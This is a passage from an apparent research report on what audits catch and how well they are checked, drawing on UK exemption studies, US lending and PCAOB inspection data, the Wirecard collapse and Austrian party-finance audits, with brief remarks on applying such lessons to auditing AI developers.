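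Making audits compulsory does not entirely remove a company's choice about whether to be audited, because some companies ignore the law. The English law firm Axiom Ince failed in October 2023 with £64 million of client money missing. According to Tax Policy Associates' *Axiom Ince* (2025), the firm had unlawfully filed unaudited accounts, and its outside accountants had signed them off without noticing that they needed an audit.

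Much of the research on audit exemptions comes from the United Kingdom, where companies file their accounts with Companies House, a public register. Every company needed an audit until 1994, when the government exempted the smallest ones. It has raised the size limits several times since. According to Norman, an audit compliance director writing for SME Today, a private company is generally exempt for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2025 if it meets two of three conditions: up to 50 employees, up to £7.5 million in assets and up to £15 million in turnover.

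### Errors in British accounts

Clatworthy and Peel (2013), in *The impact of voluntary audit and governance characteristics on accounting errors*, compared audited and unaudited accounts in a large sample of British private companies. They counted accounts as wrong if the company later filed an amended version after its directors or Companies House found a problem. Audited accounts were about half as likely to be wrong as unaudited ones, after allowing for other recorded differences between the companies.

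Halving the error rate prevents few amendments, because companies seldom amend their accounts. Clatworthy and Peel (2021) examined 1,033,032 small unaudited companies with financial years ending in 2009 or 2010 in *Reporting Accountant Appointments and Accounting Restatements*, and only 6,428 of them, or 0.62%, had filed amended accounts. If audits halved that rate, they would prevent about three amendments per thousand companies. Some of those amendments would not change a financial figure. Clatworthy and Peel read a random sample of 80 amended accounts for their 2013 study, and just under 70% of the amendments changed a figure in the financial statements, while the others fixed problems such as missing notes or bad formatting.

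Only about 3% of small independent companies chose to have an audit, and their directors may have been more careful than those of other companies. The researchers could adjust for factors such as a company's size, finances and board, but not for how careful its directors were, because no register records that. This is the main reason to doubt that audits caused the whole difference.

#### Restatements as a measure of truth

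A restatement is good evidence that the original accounts were wrong, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that they were right, because somebody has to notice an error and act on it. In the research on American restatements and enforcement cases that Clatworthy and Peel cite, the yearly rate is under 1%, far lower than Dyck and colleagues' estimate of 10% for fraud at large listed companies. Small British companies are a different population, but outsiders examine their accounts even less closely.

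Clatworthy and Peel argue that undetected errors probably make the benefit of professional help look smaller than it is, because companies without help are the most likely to have errors that nobody found. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unaudited accounts are wrong and their directors notice 5% of the errors, while 50 of 1,000 audited accounts are wrong and the auditor notices 10% of the errors the following year. Each group files five amendments, although the unaudited group has twice as many errors. But an auditor who missed an error the first time may be reluctant to point it out later. If so, audited companies could file fewer amendments without having fewer errors.

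Restatements can also rise because auditing has improved. They increased sharply in the United States after Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and Clatworthy and Peel attribute the rise partly to auditors and managers being more vigilant after the Enron scandal.

#### Help from an accountant who does not audit

Just over half of the companies in the 2021 study had an outside accountant prepare their accounts. These accountants do not test the company's records or give any assurance, but companies that used one were about 17% less likely to file amended accounts. As with audits, companies choose whether to hire an accountant, which weakens this evidence. Still, it suggests that part of the benefit of an audit comes from having a competent accountant, whether or not that person is independent.

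Evidence from Norway supports the same conclusion. Downing and Langli (2018), as described by Clatworthy and Peel, used the tax authority's scores for how well companies followed tax and accounting rules. When Norway made audits optional for smaller companies, the scores of those that opted out fell, but they fell less when an outside accountant or audit firm prepared the accounts.

In the United States, Badertscher and colleagues (2023) found that a review, which gives only limited assurance, achieved 94% of the improvement in reporting quality that an audit achieved over statements companies prepared alone. A review cost roughly half as much as an audit. This is a strong argument for lighter checks where the main problem is honest mistakes, but a much weaker one where the problem is deception. A manager who invents sales may well fool a reviewer who asks questions but does little testing,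 and the invented sales may never show up in the researchers' measure of quality.

### Credit ratings and investment after the audit became optional

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used a British exemption to separate two reasons lenders might value an audit: the assurance it provides and the signal a company sends by choosing it. They focused on companies that kept their audits after they became optional. These companies received the same assurance as before, but outsiders could now see that they wanted to be audited. Their credit ratings rose. Companies that dropped the audit had their ratings cut.

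If the auditing did not change, the upgrades cannot be due to more accurate accounts. They fit the argument that choosing to be audited can signal a company's honesty. The downgrades are harder to interpret, since a company that dropped its audit both lost the assurance and sent a bad signal. Credit agencies may also mark such companies down as a matter of policy. One agency, Graydon, warned publicly that companies abandoning audits risked their ratings (Accountancy Age, *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy*, 2016). Neither the upgrades nor the downgrades therefore measure how many accounts were wrong.

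In *Real effects of the audit choice*, Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) examined what companies did after lenders and investors could see whether a company had chosen to be audited. Those that chose an audit took on more debt, invested more and performed better. However, a company planning to expand might keep its audit because it expects to need a loan, so the plan could explain both the audit and the investment. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of finance and weaker for those that had other ways to reassure lenders. This would fit with the audit choice itself persuading lenders, but companies short of finance also have the most reason to keep an audit when they want to borrow.

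The British results also mean that compulsory audits have a drawback besides the fee, because they take this signal away from honest companies. Whether this loss outweighs the benefit depends on how many errors the audits would prevent, which the ratings don't measure.

### American lenders and audited statements

Minnis (2010), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, studied American private companies, which generally need no audit by law. The company Sageworks gave him confidential access to financial statements that accounting firms and banks had entered in its database between 2001 and 2008. After removing incomplete and extreme records, he had up to 26,005 company-years for his main tests. About a quarter of the statements were audited, and outside accountants had reviewed or compiled the rest, so the sample included no companies that prepared their statements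 alone.

He estimated that an audit reduced a company's interest rate by 0.64 percentage points. For a company with $3.6 million of debt, the average in his sample, this saves about $23,000 a year, roughly the price of the audit. Lenders also seemed to rely more on audited figures. For instance, companies with more buildings and equipment relative to their total assets had lower interest rates, and the difference was larger if their figures were audited.

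#### Accruals as a measure of truth

Minnis also tested whether the audited figures were more informative, using accruals. An accrual is the difference between the profit that a company records and the cash that has come in. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the December profit includes money that the company does not yet have. Managers have to estimate some accruals, such as how many customers will pay, which makes them easier to get wrong or manipulate than cash. Minnis therefore checked how well this year's figures predicted next year's cash, using a model of the form

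next year's cash flow = a + b × this year's cash flow + c × this year's accruals.

A larger c means that more of each dollar of accruals shows up in the following year's cash. Minnis estimated the model separately for audited and unaudited companies. Both b and c were larger for audited companies, and the gap in c was about twice the gap in b. The gap in c was concentrated in smaller companies, which probably have less accounting expertise of their own.

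An audit should have little effect on how steady a company's cash flow is, so the gap in b suggests that audited companies had steadier businesses. This could also explain some of the gap in c, but probably not all of it, because the gap was larger for accruals, where an auditor has more to correct.

How well accounts predict cash is an imperfect measure of whether they are true. An honest estimate of what customers owe will turn out wrong if a large customer unexpectedly goes bankrupt. Managers can also make misleading accounts look steady and predictable by moving profit from good years to bad ones. If a company leaves a debt out of its accounts every year, the accruals may show nothing unusual. The measure is also hard to use in Britain because about 85% of small private companies there do not publish an income statement, according to Clatworthy and Peel.

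#### Objections to the interest-rate result

Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, raised several objections to Minnis's method. The database did not record the interest rate on any loan, so Minnis divided each company's interest expense by its average debt. An audit can change that ratio without changing what the lender charges. If a company pays $70,000 in interest and reports $1 million of debt, its rate appears to be 7%. If the auditor finds another $100,000 of debt whose interest was already recorded, the rate appears to fall to 6.36%, a drop of 64 basis points, which is exactly Minnis's estimate. An auditor could also find unrecorded interest, which would make the rate look higher.

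Minnis tried to account for companies choosing whether to be audited by using an instrument, a variable that affects whether a company has an audit but is not otherwise connected with its interest rate. He used the share of companies in each state that had audits, reasoning that states differ in their accountant licensing rules and business taxes. That share ranged from 8.1% to 38.5%, and conference participants doubted that such rules could explain so wide a range. A state's wealth or mix of industries could affect both audits and interest rates. Minnis controlled for industry and state restrictions on bank branches, and he found similar results when he matched audited companies with similar unaudited ones, but neither step rules out all other differences.

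Cassar also looked at a Federal Reserve survey that recorded details of actual loans. Audited companies paid lower rates, but the link was not statistically significant once he accounted for company size. This is a serious concern because the audited companies in Minnis's data were on average nearly three times as large as the others. However, only 411 of the surveyed companies that answered the question about audits had recently obtained a loan, so the test could easily have missed an effect of half a percentage point.

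Comparing the same company before and after its audit status changed would deal with some of these problems, but Minnis could find only 31 companies that had changed. In a working paper on South Korea, Kim, Simunic and colleagues (2007) studied 840 such companies and found that their borrowing costs fell after they started having audits. However, a company may start having audits just as it becomes larger and safer, in which case its borrowing costs would have fallen anyway.

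Other studies disagree on whether audited companies borrow more cheaply. Huq, Hartwig and Rudholm (2022), in *Do audited firms have a lower cost of debt?*, estimated a saving in Sweden close to Minnis's, and found no additional benefit from using a large, well-known audit firm. Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026), in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, found that companies with voluntary audits paid much more to borrow. Allee and Yohn (2009) found no clear difference among small American companies.

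| Study | Companies | Interest rate of audited companies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | South Korea, 9,168 company-years | About 0.60 lower |
| Minnis | United States, up to 26,005 company-years | 0.64 lower |
| Huq and colleagues | Sweden | 0.47 lower |
| Allee and Yohn | United States, 1,481 companies | No significant difference |
| Ichev and colleagues | 7,420 small companies without a legal duty to have an audit, 2006–2022 | About 1.7 higher |

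Ichev and colleagues also found that the earnings of audited companies predicted future performance less well, the reverse of Minnis's result. They think that risky companies have audits because they could not otherwise borrow, and that lenders then charge them for the risk. If so, the higher rates don't show that audits do harm. Minnis's lower rates don't show that audits make accounts accurate either. Interest rates are a poor measure of accuracy, because a bank may charge a company more after an auditor makes it admit a hidden loss, even though its accounts have improved.

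### When the auditors got an inspector

Every listed American company must have an audit, so researchers cannot compare audited companies with unaudited ones. They can instead study what happened when an independent body began to inspect the auditors. American audit firms used to review one another's work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

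*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) took effect. These firms had worse records in peer reviews and inspections than the ones that stayed. After the switch, their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, which is an auditor's warning that a company may not survive. On this evidence, inspections helped by driving out weak auditors, whether or not the remaining firms improved.

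A new auditor may issue more warnings to be safe, and an unnecessary warning does not make accounts more accurate. The law also changed much besides inspections, such as requiring chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, so the departures and the extra warnings cannot all be attributed to the inspectors.

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) uses a better method to separate the effect of inspections from that of the rest of the law. The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors got to that auditor. The researchers could therefore use a difference-in-differences design to compare companies already under the new oversight with companies not yet under it. They measured how strongly share prices reacted when a company's reported profits differed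 from what investors had expected. Investors should react less to profits they think may be false.

Share prices reacted more strongly once the oversight began, and trading around annual reports increased. Because the oversight began at staggered times, a single event, such as the end of the Enron scandal, is unlikely to explain these changes. They show that investors trusted the accounts more. Investors had money at stake, so their trust probably had some basis, but it could still have been misplaced, as it was with Enron.

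### Foreign auditors that inspectors could not visit

Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States, and their auditors must register with the PCAOB. For years some governments refused to let its inspectors in, usually citing sovereignty or confidentiality. China refused until 2022. As a result, only some of the foreign companies listed on the same American exchanges had auditors who faced inspection.

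Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses (serious flaws in a company's internal controls) than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings management, where managers use accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier. Researchers usually infer earnings management from accruals that are larger than a statistical model predicts, so this last finding has the weaknesses of any accrual measure.

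Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, such as having weaker courts or more state-owned companies. Lamoreaux also compared the groups before and after inspections began, which removes the effect of any differences between countries that stayed constant. However, a country that admitted inspectors might have been tightening its own audit rules in the same years, and the comparison would then attribute the effects of both changes to the inspections.

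*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2020) examines clients of foreign auditors that the PCAOB did inspect. These companies raised more outside finance and invested more after the inspections. As with the British companies that kept their audits, this shows that lenders and investors responded, but not that the accounts had become more accurate.

This is the closest that research on company accounts comes to measuring the value of access, but it concerns the inspector's access to the auditor's files. The auditors in both groups could already examine their clients' books. The results therefore support checking auditors' work, as the backchecks in Gujarat did, but give little evidence about how much an auditor of an AI developer would gain from seeing more of the developer's records.

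Checking auditors can also make them too cautious. Stuber and Hogan (2021), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?*, studied the allowances that American banks set aside for loans they expect to go bad, which can be checked against later losses. PCAOB inspections cover the audits of listed banks but not those of private banks. After inspections, the allowances of listed banks became more conservative and less accurate than those of private banks. An auditor has more to fear from an inspector who thinks an allowance is too small than from one who thinks it is too large, so it is safer to ask for a larger allowance even when a smaller one would be more accurate.

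## What auditors miss: inspection results and accounting frauds

The inspectors who made bank auditors more cautious also publish how often audit work falls short. After an auditor signs its opinion, the inspectors read parts of the working papers and question the audit team. The usual American measure of these shortcomings is the Part I.A deficiency rate, named after a section of the PCAOB's inspection reports. It is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or on the company's internal controls over them.

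This rate fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, it fell to 8%.

| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
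| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

The Big Four have had low deficiency rates before. Their rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, then rose to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

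The British audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), found that 79% of the 116 audits it inspected in 2025/26 needed no more than limited improvements, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). Three needed significant improvements, down from ten the year before. At the six largest firms, the share needing no more than limited improvements was 74%, 76%, 74%, 86% and 83% over the last five years. At smaller firms it was only 46%, but that is six audits out of 13, so one more audit at that standard would have raised the share by almost eight points.

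The PCAOB counts audits that lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, while the FRC grades the quality of the work it reviewed, so the PCAOB's 23% is not comparable with the 21% of audits outside the FRC's 79%.

### What a deficiency says about the accounts

An audit deficiency does not prove that the accounts are wrong, and inspectors usually have too little information to tell whether they are, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The audit firm often has to do more work, which may confirm its original opinion or uncover a misstatement it missed.

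Audit inspections seldom lead to corrected accounts. In 2025 only one of 312 inspected audits resulted in a restatement, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession. The 312 figure matches the number of audits inspected at the six largest firms. About 39 of the 312 were deficient, so if the restatement came from one of these, roughly one deficient audit in 40 involved accounts that were found to be materially wrong.

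That is somewhat reassuring, but the firm that does the extra work also signed the original opinion and would be embarrassed to find it wrong. Inspectors also review only some parts of each audit, so a fraud in another part would lead to no deficiency finding and no restatement.

The kinds of deficiency that inspectors find are at least as informative as the deficiency rate. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the most common problems at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two largest American firms after the Big Four, were in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports that the auditors relied on. The second problem matters for any self-report, because an auditor can calculate correctly from a client's spreadsheet and still learn nothing if the spreadsheet is false.

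In Britain, the FRC most often found fault with the audit of impairment, the loss a company must record when an asset, such as a factory or an acquired business, is worth less than the value in its books. Inspectors had findings in 49% of the audits where they looked at impairment, compared with 24% for revenue. Most of the impairment findings concerned how well the auditor had challenged management's assumptions.

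### Which audits the inspectors choose

The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because it considers them risky, and some at random. The audit firm has no say in the choice, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures*. Inspectors then concentrate on the parts of the audit that are complex, large or often done badly. In a report on KPMG's Canadian firm, the PCAOB (2024) warned that the audits it selects are not necessarily representative of all the firm's audits.

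Choosing risky audits probably makes the rate higher than it would be for all audits, while reading only parts of each file makes it lower than a full review would. Nobody can work out the net effect from the published figures.

In 2025/26 the FRC also inspected a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between these and the high-risk ones. This suggests that choosing high-risk audits may not distort the British results much. But the FRC inspected only 103 audits at these firms in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

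The overall American rate also depends on which firms the inspectors visit. The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the market's value, but they performed only 33% of the audits inspected in 2025 (256 of 780). An investor with money spread across the whole market is therefore less exposed to deficient audits than the 23% rate suggests. Someone relying on a small brokerage firm is more exposed, since inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

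### Better audits or softer inspectors

EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Ho and Flook report that the firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains all of the recent improvement. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been 17% in 2025 if it had kept falling along its trend since 2022. The actual rate was 8%, and the drop from 20% is far too large to be due to chance.

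At the same time, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms may challenge findings in a draft inspection report before publication, and the board can remove them. Kramer noticed that the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's four all had the same date. He suspects that some firms got findings removed, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential.

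Both explanations could be partly true. The rates had started to fall before the board changed, which counts in favour of the auditors. Someone outside the PCAOB could test the two explanations by having inspectors regrade a random sample of files from 2023 and 2025 without telling them the year. The draft findings would also show how many the board removed. The researchers in Gujarat worried that backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors they checked, and an inspector who answers to a lenient regulator poses a similar problem.

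### Who exposes frauds

Besides inspecting auditors' work, researchers can learn what auditors miss by checking how known frauds were exposed. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, which covers 1,921 cases, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. The external auditors' share was 4% in the 2020 and 2022 editions.

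Most of these cases are thefts by employees, such as false expense claims, and many are too small to be material in the accounts, so external auditors are not responsible for finding them. Only 5% of the cases involved false financial statements, although these had by far the largest median loss, $766,000. The 3% therefore shows that audits are a poor way to catch employee theft, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they catch executives who falsify the accounts.

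*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers a more relevant set of cases, 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of them, compared with 17% for employees, 13% for the media and 7% for the SEC. An employee may see a false invoice the day somebody creates it, while an auditor arrives months later and examines a sample.

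These percentages cover only frauds that somebody exposed. The same researchers' later study of former Arthur Andersen clients, which put the share exposed in normal times at about one-third, rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose a share f of companies commits fraud, whoever audits them, and a share d of these frauds normally comes to light, but a larger share D does at former Andersen clients. Researchers can observe only the frauds that surface, which are f × d of ordinary companies and f × D of former Andersen clients. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

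(f × d) / (f × D) = d / D.

If frauds surface at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, the ratio is one-third. If the scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed every fraud, the normal detection rate is also one-third. If it exposed only 80% of frauds, the normal rate is 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%. The study estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

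If a third of frauds surface and auditors expose a tenth of those, as the two studies together suggest, then auditors expose roughly one fraud in 30. The studies cover different periods and define fraud somewhat differently, so the true figure could well be half or twice that.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the DAX index of Germany's largest listed companies in 2018. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist. EY had audited it for around a decade and given its 2018 accounts a clean opinion.

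The missing money belonged to a part of the business that outsiders could not easily see. Wirecard said that partner companies processed card payments on its behalf in countries where it had no licence, and that they owed it commissions. The commissions supposedly went into escrow accounts, where a trustee held them as security. At first the trustee was in Singapore and the money was supposedly at the bank OCBC. In late 2019 Wirecard said the money had moved to a new trustee and two banks in the Philippines.

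An auditor can check a bank balance by asking the bank directly to confirm it. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY did not do this with OCBC when auditing Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018, relying instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. All of that evidence could agree even if the bank held no money, because the people who supplied it could have made it up.

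When EY got answers from the two Philippine banks in June 2020, both said that the documents showing Wirecard's balances were false. A similar letter to OCBC a few years earlier would have tested the reported balance while it was smaller. EY would then have had no basis for a clean opinion, even without knowing who had invented the figures or why.

Journalists had reported signs of fraud well before then. In early 2019, the *Financial Times* published allegations of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office, with help from Pav Gill, a former company lawyer there. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In October 2019, the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that much of the partner business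 was fictitious.

Wirecard's supervisory board then hired KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. It did not have reliable evidence for about €1 billion in the escrow accounts, and the former trustee would not cooperate. By refusing to accept the trustee's paperwork, KPMG made the gap in the evidence public, though it did not prove fraud. EY still had to sign the 2019 accounts, and after KPMG's report it could hardly do so without hearing from the banks.

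EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, which even a thorough audit might not uncover. Forged documents can indeed fool a careful auditor, but this defence is weaker for the years in which, according to the *Financial Times*, nobody asked the bank. In 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed clients and other audits of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. Losing new clients was probably a much heavier penalty than the fine for a firm of EY's size.

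### Evidence that the audited company cannot write

Evidence from outside the company can still be unreliable. The trustee was a third party, but Wirecard had introduced him, and EY had no independent way to know whether he was telling the truth. A bank confirmation is stronger because the bank keeps its own record of the balance, has little to gain from overstating it, and can reply directly to the auditor.

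International auditing standards also require auditors to choose whom to ask for confirmation, send the request themselves and receive the reply directly. Otherwise, the client could intercept the request and forge the reply. The 2003 case of the Italian dairy company Parmalat illustrates the risk. Its auditor held a letter on Bank of America's letterhead confirming €3.95 billion in an account that did not exist.

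Even a genuine reply can be false, because a customer who is part of the fraud can confirm a sale that never took place. No third party can confirm that a factory will earn what management expects, which helps to explain why impairment troubles the British inspectors so much. To find omissions, the auditor can ask each known bank to list all the company's accounts and loans, but this will not reveal a loan from a bank the auditor doesn't know about. An auditor of an AI developer might try the same method with chip suppliers and cloud providers.

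### Whether audits deter the frauds they do not catch

Defenders of auditing can reply that its main benefit is deterrence, which a count of caught frauds does not measure. If managers expect an auditor to find a false bank balance, most will not invent one, and the few who do will have found a way round the checks. Auditors may then expose very few frauds because the ones that remain are the hardest for them to catch.

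Suppose 100 companies would commit fraud if nobody audited them. If audits deter 70 of them, the other 30 commit fraud and 10 are exposed, one by its auditor. If audits deter none, all 100 commit fraud and 30 are exposed, three by their auditors. Auditors expose 10% of the known frauds in both cases, although audits prevent most of the fraud in the first case and none in the second.

The Andersen study does not settle the matter either, because all the companies in it had to be audited and nobody knows how much fraud they would have committed without an audit.

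The most direct test of deterrence would be similar to Olken's study of village roads. Before the financial year began, researchers would warn a random group of companies that auditors would confirm certain balances directly with third parties. An independent team would later check the same balances at warned and unwarned companies, without relying on the auditors' findings. If the warned companies' draft accounts had fewer false balances before the auditors made any corrections, that would be evidence of deterrence.

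Audit firms already have records of the corrections they asked clients to make before publication. If a regulator collected these records, it could see how many misstatements auditors remove that never appear in any count of frauds. The records would show how much of an audit's benefit comes from correcting drafts, which inspection results and lists of exposed frauds cannot show. They would not measure deterrence, because a manager who was deterred from cheating leaves nothing to correct.

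## Austrian party accounts since the public audit office gained new powers

Two auditors check an Austrian political party's accounts, and the second publishes what it finds. The party sends its annual report, with a private auditor's report on it, to the Rechnungshof (Court of Audit), the country's public audit office. The Rechnungshof checks the accounts again, asks for corrections, and publishes the corrected report with a list of the defects. Company auditors rarely publish such a list.

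### The rules before and after 2023

Until 2023 the Rechnungshof could check whether a party's report followed the required format and added up, but it could not look at the books behind it. If it doubted a figure, it could ask the party to explain and then have another private auditor examine the matter. Parties also faced no penalty for failing to file an annual report. According to Kurier's *Parteifinanzen*, the Communist Party (KPÖ) filed none of the required reports for 2015 to 2022 and resumed only for 2023, when fines for not filing became possible.

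Calls for stronger powers grew after May 2019, when German journalists published a secretly filmed video of Heinz-Christian Strache, the leader of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) and by then vice-chancellor. In the video, he told a woman posing as a Russian oligarch's niece that donors could pay a non-profit association instead of the party, so that the Rechnungshof would not find out. Checking the arithmetic in a party's report could not have exposed such payments. Strache denied that the party had ever received donations this way, but he resigned and the government fell.

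In 2022 parliament gave the Rechnungshof access to party records and made it responsible for auditing election spending reports too, with effect from January 2023. Section 10 of the Parties Act (JUSLINE, *§ 10 PartG Prüfung durch den Rechnungshof*) sets out the stages of the audit. The Rechnungshof checks whether a report is complete, adds up and complies with the Act. If it has "concrete indications" of an error or omission, it asks the party to explain and can demand ledgers, receipts, contracts and correspondence. If the answer does not settle the matter, it tells the party why in writing and, after at least two weeks, may inspect the relevant records at the party's offices. It refers any breach it still suspects to the UPTS, an independent tribunal for party transparency, which alone can impose a fine.

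The Rechnungshof may not start an audit, inspect a party's offices or publish a referral between the official cut-off date for a national or European election and polling day. This period lasted almost 12 weeks before the national election of September 2024. The ban stops an audit from being used against a party in the campaign, but it also keeps findings from voters when they are most likely to use them.

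Parties must report each donation above €150 within four weeks of the end of the quarter, and in 2023 they could accept at most €8,610 a year from one donor. The fine for an unreported donation is one to three times its amount. Assuming that a party that is caught must also give up the donation, a fine of three times the donation, as in the earlier example, makes hiding it profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If the fine only equals the donation, the threshold is 50%.

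Parliament amended the Act again in 2025, but the Rechnungshof applied the earlier version to the reports for 2023.

### The People's Party's report for 2023

The conservative People's Party (ÖVP), which led the federal government in 2023, filed its report for that year on 30 December 2024, three days after its private auditors signed it. The Rechnungshof, the public audit office, asked for corrections or explanations three times, and the party sent revised versions in October 2025, January 2026 and March 2026. The Rechnungshof published the result in July 2026 in *Rechenschaftsbericht 2023 Österreichische Volkspartei* (2026).

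The first version left out a property, a related organisation and some advertising income. Its figures for the income and spending of district branches were incomplete, its list of donations contained errors, and the party had to correct its entries for bank debts and for the companies in which it held stakes. The Rechnungshof gives no amounts for most of these corrections, so readers cannot tell how inaccurate the first version was. The party was able to explain nine other points, including loans and sponsorship income that had looked incomplete.

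The party had also accepted two illegal donations, one of €1,000 from a company with mostly foreign owners and one of €350 from a company partly owned by the state of Upper Austria. The party handed over both sums.

The Rechnungshof referred three matters to the UPTS. The largest concerns a magazine that the party's branch in Graz published jointly with the ÖVP group on the city council. The two are legally separate, so if the group pays the party's share of the costs, it makes a donation. They had split the cost of the three 2023 issues almost equally. The Rechnungshof went through the articles and decided that 56%, 72% and 83% of the content promoted the party, an average of 70%. The calculation was then

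70% × €63,296 − €31,743 = €12,564,

where €63,296 is the total cost and €31,743 is what the party had paid. This was €3,954 above the limit for one donor.

By the party's own count, only about 40% of the content in the same articles concerned the party, so it had paid more than its share. It argued that a councillor may comment on matters outside his own department and that political education is part of the group's work. The Rechnungshof's referral, *Mitteilung an den Unabhängigen Parteien-Transparenz-Senat* (2026), also records the party's objection that measuring each page "by the millimetre" and judging the content of articles violates its freedom of expression. The dispute is over how to classify political writing, not what the magazine cost or who paid for it, and another careful auditor could well have arrived at a figure other than 70%.

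The other two matters involve less judgement. A company had paid €7,000 to the party's business association in Styria as a membership fee, far more than the fees listed on the party's websites. When the Rechnungshof asked about it, the party recalculated the fee as €3,000, which made the remaining €4,000 an unreported donation. The party had also failed to report three donations, totalling €778, to its farmers' and women's organisations in the state of Vorarlberg. The state's own audit office had discovered these.

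The three referred sums total €17,342, or roughly €3 for every €10,000 of the about €58 million in public funding that the ÖVP received in 2023. Kurier's *3 Verstöße* (2026) concluded that the audit had found no serious misconduct, which seems fair given what the audit found. But public funding is the easiest part of a party's income to check, because the governments that paid it have their own records. Private donations would be a better comparison, and €17,342 would be a larger share of those.

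### What the other parties had to correct

Parties other than the ÖVP also had reporting problems. NEOS, a liberal party, filed a privately audited report on time but left seven donors off the list, according to the Rechnungshof's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2023 NEOS* (2025). The Greens booked excess membership payments as fees during the year and realised only later that they were donations (Rechnungshof, *Rechenschaftsbericht 2023 DIE GRÜNEN*, 2025). MFG, a small party run largely by volunteers, did not hire an auditor until almost three months after the normal filing deadline (Rechnungshof, *Rechenschaftsbericht 2023 MFG*, 2026). The KPÖ argued that an inheritance is not a donation, but the Rechnungshof rejects this view in *Rechenschaftsbericht 2023 der Kommunistischen Partei Österreichs (KPÖ) veröffentlicht* (2026).

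| Party | Versions | Result published | Examples of corrections | Referred to the UPTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEOS | 4 | May 2025 | Seven missing donors; small gifts in the wrong category | One €7,000 donation reported three months late |
| Greens | 3 | December 2025 | Missing income and spending of Vienna district groups | 14 unreported donations, €3,435 in total |
| KPÖ | 4 | May 2026 | Handed over the part of an inheritance above the donation limit | Report 17 days late; €24,993 inheritance reported almost a year late |
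| ÖVP | 4 | July 2026 | Missing property, related organisation and advertising income | €12,564 magazine donation; €4,000 excess fee; €778 in late-reported donations |
| MFG | 5, the first two without a private audit | July 2026 | Missing lists of property and related organisations | Late report; €700 in late-reported donations |

The Social Democrats (SPÖ) waited longest of these parties for their audited 2023 report to be published. The Rechnungshof's *Überprüfter Rechenschaftsbericht 2023 der SPÖ veröffentlicht* (2026) is dated 25 September 2026, almost two years after the normal filing deadline, and also announces a referral.

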